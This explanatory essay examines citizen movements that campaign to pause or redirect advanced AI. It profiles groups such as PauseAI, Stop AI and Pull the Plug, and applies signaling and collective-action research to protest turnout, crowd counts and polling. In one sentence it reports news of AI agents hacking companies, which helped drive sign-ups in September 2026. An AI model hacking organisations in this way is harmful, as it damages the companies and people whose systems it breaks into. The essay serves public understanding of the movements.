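# Secrecy, coordination and credibility in grassroots movements to pause or redirect AI

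## The groups and the choices they face

Since 2023, citizen groups have campaigned to pause, stop or redirect the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They agree that a handful of companies should not decide the technology's pace and purpose by themselves, but they disagree a good deal about what to fear and what to ask for.

Some groups want a Pause, which would halt the training of AI systems more capable than today's until developers can show that they are safe. They usually propose to do this through a binding international treaty. Others want to redirect AI because they care less about how fast it advances than about who controls it and how it affects workers, artists and the places that host its data centers.

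### Pausing AI and redirecting it

The case for a Pause starts from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Companies are trying to build it, and nobody yet knows how to make sure it would do what people want. PauseAI, the best-known Pause group, writes in its *FAQ* that current models do not threaten human existence, but that eventually one will if companies keep building stronger ones. The group argues that competition keeps any single company from slowing down, so governments have to stop all of them together, including China's.

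The worst outcome these campaigners have in mind is that advanced AI kills everyone. Estimates of this extinction risk are guesses and vary widely. PauseAI reports a mean of about 14% and a median of 5% among AI researchers in general, and an average of 30% among safety specialists, though it concedes that people who expect disaster may be more likely to specialize in safety. Some people inside the companies give similar figures. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the web page of an American campaign, reproduces a September 2026 statement by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at the AI company Anthropic, putting the chance above 10% within a decade. Shaastra's *Pause before you leap* (2026) reports that critics call such fears paranoid and accuse PauseAI's supporters of adding to the industry's hype.

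Groups that want to redirect AI respond to what it is already doing. Simone Robutti of the Tech Workers Coalition, an international network, told Shaastra that he wants technology built with democratic accountability, so that it benefits more than a few people financially. His coalition recently helped employees of the crowdfunding company Kickstarter win contract terms that protect them from being replaced by generative AI. In Mumbai and Visakhapatnam, citizen groups worried about water and power have protested against proposed data centers. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* (2026) describes artists organizing over copyright, jobs and creative control. Military use is another grievance, which Pause campaigners share. In February 2024, PauseAI members gathered outside the headquarters of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, partly because the company had changed a policy that prohibited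 military uses of its models.

The two aims are easier to combine in a protest than in a law. A treaty against training stronger models would leave today's image generators legal, so illustrators could go on losing commissions to them. Good labor and copyright rules, in turn, might not stop the race to superintelligence. The aims do have some overlap. PauseAI's treaty proposal lists a ban on training with copyrighted material among the measures that would slow development, and its head of strategy, Matilda da Rui, told Shaastra that people who lose their jobs to AI may lose their political influence too.

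These groups are often called "anti-AI", a label PauseAI rejects. PauseAI says that almost all existing AI would remain legal under its proposal and that most of its members consider themselves techno-optimists. When the AI newsletter Transformer published a guide to the protest groups in November 2025, PauseAI supporters complained about the label. One wrote that the group opposes only AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work). The newsletter then amended the article. Pull The Plug, a British group that wants to redirect AI, includes a similar disclaimer in *Let People Control AI*. The label does suit some marchers. At a London demonstration in February 2026, several protesters doubted that most people need AI tools at all, and a musician proposed licensing only legitimate uses.

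### The groups

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. PauseAI (2024) calls for a treaty among all UN member states and an international agency, similar to the one for atomic energy, with power to approve or refuse large training runs. The proposal would ban training general systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, unless their safety can be guaranteed. A system would count as more powerful if it had over 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), used over 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, or was expected to exceed GPT-4's abilities. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would be exempt. AI companies passed the GPT-4 limit long ago, and PauseAI's British branch now simply asks the government to keep them from developing the next generation of models.

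PauseAI US is a separate organization, which Holly Elmore founded and directs from Berkeley, California. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), it demonstrates on Capitol Hill, meets members of Congress and rules out illegal action. Stop AI, which does not rule out illegal action, was launched by Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter in 2024 after a dispute with PauseAI over lawbreaking. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. Neither founder is still with the group, and in April 2026 five people led it jointly.

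ControlAI began in 2023 as an offshoot of Conjecture, an AI startup. It buys advertising and courts legislators instead of holding demonstrations, and Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* calls it the most professionalized of the activist groups. Its most notable success by late 2025 was persuading British MPs and Lords to sign a statement on extinction risk. The guide also reports that David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, launched Evitable to inform and organize the public about "societal-scale risks of AI."

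Stop the AI Race holds rallies in San Francisco. It was active by March 2026, and in September it protested outside a large software conference (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). Pull the Plug started in Britain in late 2025. Its two founders are Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. The group wants binding citizens' assemblies, in which juries of ordinary people hear experts and then make decisions about AI that the government must carry out. This demand is about procedure, so an assembly could in principle vote against a Pause.

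Irreplaceable is the newest large group. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions launched it in August 2026 to press for federal legislation, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026).

| Group | Start | Main demand | Usual methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | May 2023, Utrecht | Treaty halting the training of more powerful general AI | Lawful protest, lobbying, public information |
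| PauseAI US | By 2024 | A pause on the most powerful AI | Lawful protest, meetings with Congress |
| Stop AI | 2024, San Francisco Bay Area | Ban on developing AGI | Blockades and other civil disobedience |
| ControlAI | 2023 | Government action to prevent superintelligence | Advertising, polling, work with legislators |
| Pull the Plug | Late 2025, UK | Binding citizens' assemblies on AI | Marches, public assemblies, local groups |
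| Evitable | By November 2025 | Public action on society-wide AI risks | Public information and organizing |
| Stop the AI Race | Active by March 2026 | An end to the race between AI companies | Rallies |
| Irreplaceable | August 2026, US | "Freeze AI Now" | Walkouts, petitions, coalition-building |

### From an open letter to the marches of late 2026

In March 2023, about a week after GPT-4 appeared, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a letter asking all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but the labs did not stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, had refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an essay for TIME, he argued that the real danger begins once AI becomes smarter than humans, and that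 the thresholds on the way there may not be obvious, which is a reason to stop early.

PauseAI took its name from the letter and held its first protest that May, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. By October, it could coordinate protests in several countries on one day (Campaign for AI Safety, 2023). It next targeted Bletchley Park in England, where governments met in November 2023 for the first AI Safety Summit. ControlAI flew a blimp over the summit. Protests took place in thirteen countries before the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, according to *Why Protesters Are Demanding Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024).

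Activists escalated their tactics in 2025. Police arrested three Stop AI protesters at OpenAI's doors in February, and in September a few activists went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices.

In 2026 the alliances widened. PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug marched together past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta on 28 February. In its press release, PauseAI (2026) officially asked the company chiefs to publicly support a pause, but the speeches went well beyond that request. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes one speaker who hardly mentioned AI and talked instead about her legal victory over Apple's App Store pricing. In March *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* listed PauseAI and ControlAI alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. In April someone tried to firebomb the home of Sam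 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and had to answer questions about the suspect, who had used their online forums.

*Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that in September tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days, after news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of extinction from people who worked in the labs. The group's director, Joseph Miller, gave much of the credit to Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic. So the trigger came largely from outside the movement, though after three years of organizing there was already a group for newly alarmed people to join.

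Three large mobilizations followed. On 20 October Irreplaceable held a walkout across 50 American cities and college campuses, with eighteen partner organizations that included Evitable, Stop the AI Race, National Nurses United and the Women's March. PauseAI held what it called its largest rally on 21 November. On 5 December Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led a "March Against The Machines" from the BBC's headquarters in London to Downing Street (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). While PauseAI had demanded a moratorium, this march asked for state control over AI and over the growth of data centers. Kumar (2026), writing in Telugu in *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, reports that the marchers also complained about jobs and inequality.

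### What the groups have to decide

Whether such a minister listens depends partly on what the sociologist Charles Tilly called WUNC (worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment), which a movement must display to be taken seriously. Worthiness means sober conduct, or the company of people the audience already respects. Unity shows in shared slogans, numbers in headcounts and signatures, and commitment in what people will endure for the cause. Commitment is the hardest to fake, which is why a hunger strike can work as a costly signal, an act that observers believe because insincere people would rarely go through with it. PauseAI makes a milder version of this claim about ordinary protest, saying that it shows a willingness to spend time and energy.

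A group can rarely improve its worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment all at once. A broad coalition adds numbers but strains unity, and an arrest may convince one observer that the group is committed and another that it is unworthy. Most decisions AI groups face involve trade-offs like these.

One choice is between open and closed organizing. Open organizing lets anyone join and makes plans, meetings and names visible, while closed organizing restricts membership, plans or decisions to vetted people. PauseAI coordinates mostly on Discord, a chat platform, and the suspect in the Altman attack had posted 34 messages on the group's public server. PauseAI US says it vets volunteers. The "inside game," the older practice among AI safety advocates of working through labs, think tanks and government offices, is different from closed organizing. ControlAI, for example, plays an inside game, but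 the statement it asks legislators to sign is public.

Groups must also decide how many demands to make and how many reasons to give for them. Full message discipline means that all spokespeople repeat one agreed demand and one agreed reason for it. Grace (2026), in *Memo*, proposes something close to this, a group called Firebell whose members would join by endorsing a single statement that AI poses a dire threat to humanity. PauseAI US holds to one demand but welcomes any reason for it, according to its organizing director, Felix de Simone, in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* In the same article, the writer Anton Leicht disagrees with him about mass campaigning and expects a broad movement to end up supporting misguided proposals. A related danger is co-optation, in which stronger political actors redirect a movement's energy toward their own ends. Some safety advocates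 already suspect AI companies of doing this by pointing to their own safety research while building ever more powerful models.

Groups also have to decide whether to professionalize, which means shifting work from volunteers to paid staff with defined roles. PauseAI describes itself as a community of volunteers coordinated by a non-profit, while Pull The Plug's *About Us* page lists a content lead, a fundraising lead and a tech lead. Gates (2026) argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that groups of this kind have far too little money, though Gates founded one of them and so has an interest in the matter. Funding can also lead to accusations of astroturfing, which means passing off a campaign directed by a paying sponsor as spontaneous citizen action.

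The groups divide most sharply over lawbreaking. Civil disobedience is deliberate, nonviolent lawbreaking by people who accept the legal consequences. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares Stop AI's preference for civil disobedience to the approach of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, and *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* presents the group's blockades as a way to show worried members of the public that they too can act. Moderate groups have a stake in the outcome because a radical group can increase or reduce support for moderates with the same cause, which is known as the radical flank effect.

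The last choice is how to balance central control and local freedom. Many movements settle on a federation, in which self-governing local or national groups share a charter and a name. PauseAI, which had chapters in 15 countries by August 2026, looks much like one. Sharing a name carries risks, even for organizations that are formally separate. After the attack on Altman's home, Elmore ended up answering reporters' questions about messages on the global PauseAI server, which was not one of her organization's channels.

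## What makes a protest believable to politicians

Most of these choices affect how a group looks to politicians, who seldom know its members. When 300 people march about AI, a member of parliament learns what those 300 people think. She would rather know what the tens of thousands of voters in her constituency think, and nearly all of them stayed at home. The march should sway her only as far as it is good evidence of those voters' views.

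### Why cost makes a protest informative

*A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993) models how a political leader can learn from a protest. Each citizen has some private information about how well the current policy is working. An illustrator, for instance, knows whether she has lost commissions since image generators appeared. The leader sees only how many people protest. Protesting takes time and perhaps a day's pay, and one extra marcher hardly changes the outcome, so everyone has a reason to stay at home and let others protest, which economists call the free-rider problem. Lohmann shows that some people may still find it worthwhile to march, and that a rational leader will treat the size of the protest as a cue to how well the policy is working.

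The size of a protest is a useful cue to politicians because marching takes effort, so people who have seen nothing worrying mostly stay away. If marching took no effort, people with the mildest complaints would join in and a large crowd would mean little.

The leader also has to consider who came. Some extremists march regardless of what they know, hoping to manipulate her decision, so they make the crowd bigger without giving her any information. Other people are so indifferent that nothing they learn would make them march, so she can't find out what they know either. The most informative marchers are moderates, who come only if their own experience has alarmed them.

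In *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* (Lohmann, 1995), people can act for the status quo, act against it or stay at home, and the policymaker learns from those who stay at home as well as those who act. Other voters may also learn from a protest. In *Information Aggregation Through Costly Political Action*, the electorate sees how many people act before an election and revises its view of whether the challenger's policy would be better. This gives a politician another reason to care about the size of a crowd, even if she has already made up her mind.

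A worked example shows how much the make-up of a crowd can matter. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that her constituents care strongly about AI. The odds are then 30 to 70, or about 0.43. She sees a crowd of a kind that is three times as likely to appear if they do care as if they don't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, says:

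new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if the belief is true

Her odds become about 1.29, or a probability of 56%. Now suppose the protest looks exactly the same, but an aide recognizes the marchers as the usual activists. They would probably have turned up anyway, so the protest is only slightly more likely if constituents care than if they don't, say 1.2 times as likely. Her odds then rise to just 0.51, or a probability of 34%.

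The same calculation works for repeat marches and poorly attended ones. If a second crowd of entirely new people followed, again with a factor of three, the legislator's estimate would rise to about 79%. If the same people came back, she would learn that they are persistent, but her estimate would stay near 56%. If a heavily advertised march drew a turnout so poor that it was only half as likely in a worried constituency as in an unworried one, her initial 30% would fall to about 18%. A small group therefore takes a risk by calling a march. These factors are invented, and no legislator calculates them, but a sensible one would shift her view in the same directions.

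Lohmann's model fits AI protests about jobs better than those about extinction risk. Illustrators and call-center workers know firsthand what AI is doing to their jobs, but few people who march about extinction risk have private information about whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Politicians can therefore learn something from these marches about how worried voters are, but very little about how much worry is warranted. People who work in the labs are better placed to know, which may be one reason why Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought PauseAI UK more supporters than its marches had. Still, voters' worry may be enough to persuade a politician who wants to be re-elected.

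### What moved Belgian politicians

It is hard to tell from ordinary protests whether politicians respond this way, because big marches tend to happen when opinion is already shifting. Wouters and Walgrave (2017) avoided this problem in *Demonstrating Power* by running an experiment. Between March and May 2015, their team surveyed 269 Belgian politicians, including 12 ministers and six party leaders. This was 65% of those they approached, a high response rate for such busy people.

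Interviewers visited the politicians in their Brussels offices and showed each of them two fictional television news items on a laptop. Both were about a minute long, carried the public broadcaster's logo and covered a march for a more humane, quicker and clearer asylum procedure. The demand was the same in every version, but each version showed the marchers as either weak or strong on each of Tilly's four qualities (worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment). If a quality was strong in a politician's first clip, it was weak in the second, and vice versa.

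After each clip, the politicians answered questions on scales from 0 to 10. The researchers combined the answers into three scores: how much the issue mattered to the politicians, how far they agreed with the marchers, and how likely they were to act, for example by taking a public stance or asking a question in parliament. The table shows the gain in points from replacing the weak version with the strong one. An asterisk marks a gain too large to attribute to chance.

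| Quality | Weak version | Strong version | Importance | Agreement | Intended action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | About 500 people, much less than expected | More than 5,000, much more than expected | 0.35* | 0.28* | 0.44* |
| Unity | Some want asylum reform, others peace in Syria | Everyone gives the same message | 0.28* | 0.35* | 0.35* |
| Worthiness | Broken shop windows, scuffles, arrests | Calm, no incidents | 0.03 | 0.38* | 0.12 |
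| Commitment | No further protest planned | Second march in ten days, another planned | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Higher turnout and greater unity raised all three scores. Good behavior made politicians more sympathetic but not more willing to act. Commitment had no clear effect on any score, although a separate analysis found that it made politicians somewhat more inclined to mention the march to colleagues. But promising another march next week is a mild form of commitment, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of something like a hunger strike.

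Coalitions can learn the most from the result for unity. Wouters and Walgrave conclude that the extra cause, peace in Syria, hurt the protesters because it blurred their message. Hardly anyone in Belgian politics opposed peace in Syria, so the politicians can't have rated the protesters lower for holding an unpopular view.

The result for numbers is harder to interpret. The strong clip had ten times as many marchers as the weak one, but its voiceover also described the turnout as higher than expected, so politicians may have been reacting to the headcount, the surprise or both. By Lohmann's reasoning, surprise is the more likely explanation, because a leader already sure that 5,000 people would come learns nothing from the turnout.

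None of these effects is large. A march strong on all four qualities scored an average of 6.4 for agreement, compared with 5.3 for one weak on all four. The politicians' existing beliefs mattered far more. The researchers estimated that a French-speaking, left-wing specialist who fully supported asylum seekers would score 8.6, and that politician's exact opposite would score 2.4. However, they found no sign that friendly politicians responded to the four qualities differently from hostile ones.

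Wouters and Walgrave acknowledge that they studied only one country, one issue and one set of clips. They also suspect that politicians were hard to persuade on asylum because they already had firm views, and that protests about newer issues have more potential to persuade. If so, AI groups might do better than the asylum protesters did in the Belgian study. However, the politicians were only saying what they would consider doing, minutes after watching a clip. These early reactions are still worth studying because, as Leuschner (2024) points out, policy change becomes more likely once politicians meet protesters or take up the issue within their own party. Leuschner adds that few studies have looked at how politicians react to different types of protest.

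Ordinary citizens seem to look for something slightly different. *The Persuasive Power of Protest* (2019) reports two similar experiments with members of the public, one in Belgium about asylum and one in the United States about Black Lives Matter and police brutality. In both, viewers were more supportive when the demonstrators were diverse, well behaved and united, while size and commitment had no consistent effect. In the American experiment, part of the increase in support came from viewers identifying more with the demonstrators. Diversity had made no significant difference to the Belgian politicians, perhaps because politicians count potential votes while citizens ask whether the marchers are like them. These experiments also used edited news clips, neither was about AI, and people's existing views again had a strong influence.

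Some evidence also comes from real protests. *The Complex Agenda-Setting Power of Protest* (Walgrave and Vliegenthart) followed 25 issues in Belgium from 1993 to 2000 and found that demonstrations affected how much attention an issue received in parliament, government and legislation. *The Media as a Dual Mediator of the Political Agenda Setting Effect* (Vliegenthart, Walgrave and colleagues) found that media coverage of protest influenced what members of parliament asked about in six West European countries. Politicians can pay attention to an issue without agreeing with the protesters, let alone passing a law. But because the media plays this role, most politicians respond to the crowd as the news describes it, including its reported size.

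### How large the AI protests have been

PauseAI's leaders think about their protests in similar terms. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes cite Tilly's four qualities and call the group's protests "signalling devices" for the size and seriousness of its constituency. They describe a PauseAI conference in Brussels in February 2026 where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group's position. She still asked for more public support, because she needed evidence that voters would back her if she acted.

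The evidence that the marches have provided depends partly on who counted the crowd. Transformer estimated that 300 people attended the London march of 28 February 2026 at its peak, and PauseAI claimed "more than 300". Pull the Plug's figure of 500 is compatible with both because it covered the whole day, including the assembly afterwards. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a media volunteer describes walking in the same march with "thousands of other people", which is incompatible with all three figures.

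The size of the PauseAI march of 21 November is less clear. Haberler's *Londra'da yüzlerce eylemci yapay zeka düzenlemesi için Downing Sokağı'na yürüdü* (2026), a Turkish news report, put the crowd in the hundreds, as did Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* (2026). Mills put it at around 1,000 without saying who had counted.

| Date | Protest | Reported turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
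| 2023 | PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind, London | 2 | Joseph Miller, in Foot |
| Summer 2025 | PauseAI, London | A few dozen | Transformer |
| 28 February 2026 | PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, London | About 300 at the peak; 500 over the day; "thousands" | Transformer; Pull the Plug; Extinction Rebellion UK |
| 17 September 2026 | Stop the AI Race, outside the Dreamforce conference, San Francisco | About two dozen | Torrez |
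| 20 October 2026 | Irreplaceable's walkout, OpenAI's San Francisco office | About two dozen | KQED |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI UK, London | "Hundreds"; around 1,000 | Haberler and Anadolu Agency; Mills |
| 5 December 2026 | Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug, London | Hundreds | Mills |

London's protests grew from a few dozen people in the summer of 2025 to 300 the following February. That growth might have impressed a politician who remembered the earlier protests, but it would not have impressed one who compared the turnout with London's big marches for other causes. It was also small by the standard of the Belgian experiment, in which a turnout of 500 represented disappointment in a much smaller country.

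San Francisco's figures are harder to present as growth. During Irreplaceable's 50-site walkout in October, only about two dozen people stood outside the office of the country's best-known AI company. If every site had drawn the same number, the national total would have been around 1,200. But the walkout took place on a Tuesday. Leaving work or class is a bigger sacrifice than giving up part of a Saturday, so by Lohmann's logic each of those two dozen people should count for more than a weekend marcher.

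The February march in London offered some evidence that moderates had turned out. Transformer's reporter asked marchers about a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that had dominated AI news all week, and found that they hadn't been following it. The march had evidently attracted people who don't keep up with the industry, and their presence should interest politicians most. Some of the crowd may still have been seasoned campaigners, since the organizers had support from Global Action Plan, which coordinated protests against data centers the same weekend.

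December's march may have been easier to dismiss. Extinction Rebellion often protests in London, and a minister who saw its name could reasonably conclude that these were the usual activists. The marchers also took the same route as PauseAI's supporters had two weeks before. How much they added to the earlier signal depends on how many of them had also marched in November.

The two marches also differed in unity. The protesters Anadolu Agency interviewed in November gave much the same reason for coming, that AI might escape human control or wipe out humanity. For December, Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* listed misinformation, surveillance, data centers, copyright, privacy, pressure on public services and harm to marginalized groups. It invited people to join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. The march had a common demand for democratic oversight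 and regulation, but someone watching the evening news could easily have got the same impression as the Belgian politicians who saw the clip with the Syria banner.

Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, told the February crowd that when people with such different concerns all say "slow down", it may be time to listen. The argument is sound, because agreement among people who started with different concerns is better evidence than agreement among friends, but it works only if they are asking for the same thing and reporters notice.

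### Disputed counts and vague claims

Uncertainty about a crowd's size reduces what a politician can learn from it, apart from any doubt about whether a sponsor paid people to attend. Suppose the legislator from the earlier example would put the chance that her constituents care at 56% after a march of 1,000 people and at 34% after a march of 300. If she sees both crowd counts reported and thinks they are equally likely to be right, she would put the chance at about 45%. If 1,000 people did march, the group has lost half the benefit of bringing 1,000 people instead of 300, because nobody produced a count she could trust.

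Exaggerating turnout gives a politician a reason to doubt the organizer's next figure too. Wouters and Walgrave note that groups with minority views benefit from seeming more popular than they are, and that Tilly himself thought a movement's displays were more appearance than reality. Politicians presumably know this. An organizer who would report "thousands" after any march is like Lohmann's extremist, who would march whatever he knew, and a sensible listener learns nothing from either of them. PauseAI's "more than 300" is much more useful because it is modest and agrees with the estimate in Transformer.

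Claims of record turnout are vaguer. In October 2023, a post titled *Tomorrow, the largest AI safety protest ever* announced a record before the protest had taken place, and measured its size by its seven locations in six countries. PauseAI called the February 2026 march the largest ever protest focused specifically on AI, and in November it described another rally as its largest so far. All of these claims may be true, but breaking a record proves little when the previous one was a few dozen people. A politician who hears "largest" without a number can't tell whether 50 people attended or 50,000.

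Online support raises the opposite problem, since the numbers can be huge but take very little effort to produce. Da Rui and Fournes argue that representatives judge letters from constituents by their volume and the engagement behind them, yet they favor tools that let a supporter register concern in a minute. A message that takes a minute is weak evidence of engagement, just as a march would be if attending took no effort. PauseAI UK's November march drew around 1,000 people at most, two months after the reported rush of tens of thousands of sign-ups. Even if every marcher had come from that list, no more than one in twenty of the people on it took part. A politician might conclude that the new supporters don't care very much, though spending a day in London also takes far more effort than filling in a form.

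## How private concern becomes turnout

The gap between PauseAI UK's sign-ups and its march attendance is small compared with the gap between march attendance and the level of concern in opinion polls. In February 2026, 63% of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that the polling center AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults a similar question in late September and got 64%. A week before that poll began, about two dozen people attended Stop the AI Race's rally in San Francisco.

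### What Americans tell pollsters

Many people share the campaigners' worst fear. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans are concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who are very concerned.

Support for a Pause depends heavily on how the pollster asks about it. The table compares Quinnipiac's September poll with an older Verasight poll, *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, and a Data for Progress survey reported by the progressive news site Common Dreams. Data for Progress asked about a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had just announced.

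| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025, 1,509 adults | Support or oppose a "temporary pause" on building AI that does better than people at most tasks, to last until regulation is stronger | 67% in favor (36% strongly), 16% opposed, 17% not sure |
| Data for Progress, September 2026, over 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and prohibit superintelligence permanently | 68% in favor, 25% opposed |
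| Quinnipiac, September 2026, adults | Which of four options for American AI companies comes closest to your view | 30% "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", 47% slow down |

The Verasight and Data for Progress polls had no option for people who only wanted AI to slow down, and many of those people probably said yes to a pause. Quinnipiac offered that option, and nearly half the sample chose it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports in its headline that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In June, a majority of likely voters preferred safety measures to either an outright ban or no regulation, according to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026).

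About two-thirds of Americans would probably accept a Pause, but only about a third feel strongly about one. That explains some of the low turnout at protests outside the AI companies, but not nearly all of it. Thirty percent of American adults is roughly 80 million people, and if one in a thousand of them marched, there would be 80,000 marchers.

### Why worried people stay at home

The free-rider problem is best known from *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), in which the economist Mancur Olson argued that a large group can fail to pursue a goal that every member wants. A Pause would protect people who stayed at home as much as people who marched for it.

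Fear of death probably isn't enough to overcome this. Suppose one extra marcher makes a treaty more likely by one in 100 million, and a treaty would cut her own chance of being killed by AI by five percentage points. Marching then reduces that chance by one in two billion, which is less than her risk of dying while driving a mile to the station. The same reduction for each of the world's eight billion people would save four lives on average. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a campaign against extinction risk has to start with people who care about strangers' lives as well as their own.

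Olson thought large groups could overcome free riding by offering benefits that only participants receive, as trade unions did with insurance. Marchers get few such benefits beyond good company.

Some protests grow very quickly, even though free riding should keep crowds small. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how in "Threshold Models of Collective Behavior" (1978). In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be taking part before that person will join. If 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 starts, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are taking part. But if the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the person who started.

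These two groups have average thresholds of 49.5 and 49.51, so a pollster could hardly tell them apart. The size of a crowd can therefore be a poor guide to how many people sympathize with it, and organizers can't easily predict turnout from a poll.

PauseAI UK's first protest had two participants and nearly had only one. In Granovetter's terms, Alistair Stewart, who according to Foot organized the protest, had a threshold of 0, and Joseph Miller, who joined him, had a threshold of at most 1.

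People can only respond to the opinions that others reveal. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran argued that when people hide a view to avoid trouble or ridicule, they make it look rarer, which gives others a reason to hide it too. When a few people finally speak up, others may follow surprisingly fast. Kuran used this to explain why almost nobody foresaw the East European revolutions of 1989.

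This fits some people better than others. Few Americans would be embarrassed to say that AI is moving too fast, but predicting human extinction over dinner is more awkward, and AI company employees may have jobs to protect. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he said that many colleagues in the industry privately feared AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Common Dreams quotes several current and former researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind who then backed him or raised related worries in public. This looks like the chain reaction Kuran described, but some of these researchers, including Evan Hubinger, had written openly about the danger for years.

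Even people who speak freely may not know who has heard them. The political scientist Michael Chwe argues in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that people who want to act together need common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose two colleagues would each join a walkout only if the other did. If both receive a private email about it, each may wonder whether the other read it, whereas at a staff meeting they can see each other listening to the announcement. A published poll is more like the email, because someone who reads that 63% of Americans are worried doesn't know which of her neighbors have read it too.

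September's news about AI was more like the staff meeting. Miller told Foot that it was "all over the news" and that the message had suddenly clicked. Yet in that month's Quinnipiac University Poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The comparison is loose, since PauseAI UK's new supporters were presumably mostly British. Still, if the news mainly changed what people believed about each other, sign-ups would jump while opinion barely moved.

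### When a bigger crowd keeps people away

Threshold models imply that people become more likely to march when they learn that more people are coming. Olson's argument implies the opposite, because one more person matters less in a large crowd. Economists call decisions to participate strategic complements when one person's participation encourages others to join, and strategic substitutes when it discourages them.

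In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested whether expecting more people to protest makes someone more or less likely to join. Before Hong Kong's annual pro-democracy march on 1 July 2016, they asked university students whether they planned to go and how many others would, and rewarded accurate guesses. The day before the march, they told a randomly chosen group what other students were planning, and then asked for new guesses. Students became less likely to march when they learned that more people were going than they had thought, and more likely when they learned that fewer were. The working paper, *Are Protests Games of Strategic Complements or Substitutes?*, found further support for this in the control group and in survey answers.

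The result is evidence against the idea that a growing crowd attracts more people. If it applies to AI protests, organizers who announce a record turnout in advance, as some did in October 2023, may lead a few of their supporters to decide they aren't needed and stay at home.

But the Hong Kong march was an established event that drew tens of thousands of people each year. A student who skipped it could be confident that it would be well attended without her. Someone thinking of joining a PauseAI march is more likely to worry that hardly anyone will be there. So thresholds may matter most while a protest is small, and free riding may matter most once its success seems assured. In that case, the experiment provides little evidence about protests of 300 people.

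Crowd size also matters more when taking part is dangerous. In Granovetter's best-known example, a riot, a bigger crowd lowers each person's chance of arrest. The 2016 march was legal and fairly safe, so a larger crowd offered the students little extra protection. The same is true of most AI marches, although people considering a blockade might reasonably want to know how many others will join.

The effect may also depend on whose plans people hear about. The researchers told students about the plans of their fellow students in general, most of whom they would never have met. Learning a friend's plans might have had the opposite effect.

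### Personal ties and strength of conviction

The classic evidence on how friends affect turnout comes from Freedom Summer in 1964, when civil rights groups brought students, most of them white and from the North, to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach. The work was dangerous, and in June Klansmen murdered three project workers. In "Recruitment to High-Risk Activism" (1986), the sociologist Doug McAdam compared about 720 applicants who went with about 240 who withdrew after being accepted.

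Every applicant had explained on a form why they wanted to go, and McAdam found no real difference in commitment between those who went and those who withdrew. But those who went belonged to more organizations, had done more civil rights work, and had more ties to other volunteers, including closer ones. McAdam could trace these ties because the form also asked applicants to name people who should be kept informed about their summer.

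The study shows that personal ties helped to separate the applicants who went from those who didn't. It can't show that conviction is unimportant, because all of them had felt strongly enough to apply. Students with many activist friends may also have been braver or better prepared to begin with.

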